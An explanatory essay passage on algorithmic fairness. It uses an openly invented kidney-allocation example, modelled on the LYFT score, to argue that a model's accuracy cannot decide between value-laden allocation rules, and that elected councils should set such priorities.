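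Like the health board, the county council could decide in a written policy whether the care service should prioritize need or benefit, and leave the estimates to the developers. Residents who disliked the rule would know who was responsible and could vote against the councillors.

This division has limits. A council cannot vote on the hundreds of small decisions in a model's design, and developers may present one option as the only practical one. The council could instead ask developers to report which decisions would noticeably change the list, and who would gain and lose under each alternative. The council's authority to decide also does not make its decisions fair. A council elected mainly by townspeople could openly decide to neglect the villages, so discrimination law would still be necessary.

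### Four claims about a kidney score

A score called Life Years from Transplant, or LYFT, was once proposed for allocating donated kidneys. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe it as ranking patients by how long a model predicted they would live after a transplant. The following invented example uses a similar model whose predictions are accurate and calibrated.

A hospital has 100 kidneys for 200 patients, half aged 35 and half aged 65. A transplant would add 20 years to the life of each younger patient and eight years to that of each older one. Without a transplant, 10% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones will die within two years. For simplicity, this example assumes that a transplant would prevent all of these early deaths.

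| Rule | Kidneys for younger / older patients | Years of life gained | Early deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most years gained first | 100 / 0 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Highest risk of early death first | 0 / 100 | 800 | 30 |
| Equal lottery, on average | 50 / 50 | 1,400 | 20 |

The hospital could truthfully call the first rule objective in the sense that the same files always produce the same ranking and the predictions match what happens to patients. But the second rule is just as consistent and uses the same model, so consistency and accuracy give the hospital no reason to prefer either rule.

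Whether a rule favours an age group depends on the standard used to judge it. Older patients get no kidneys under the first rule, though its defenders can say that it counts every year of life equally. The second rule treats everyone in equal danger alike but gives no kidneys to younger patients. Only the lottery gives both groups the same chance of a kidney, but it fails the first test of objectivity because a second draw would pick different people.

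All three rules fail the fourth test. Even the lottery assumes that patients who are in greater danger or have longer left to live don't have a stronger claim. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, note that two patients with the same medical need may have claims of different strength, for instance because of their ages. Records from another million patients could make the predictions more precise, but the hospital could not learn from them how much age should matter.

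LYFT never came into use. One reason was that patients whose kidneys failed earlier in life would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease less reason to protect their remaining kidney function. Testing the survival predictions on past patients would not have revealed this problem, because those patients had lived under a different rule.
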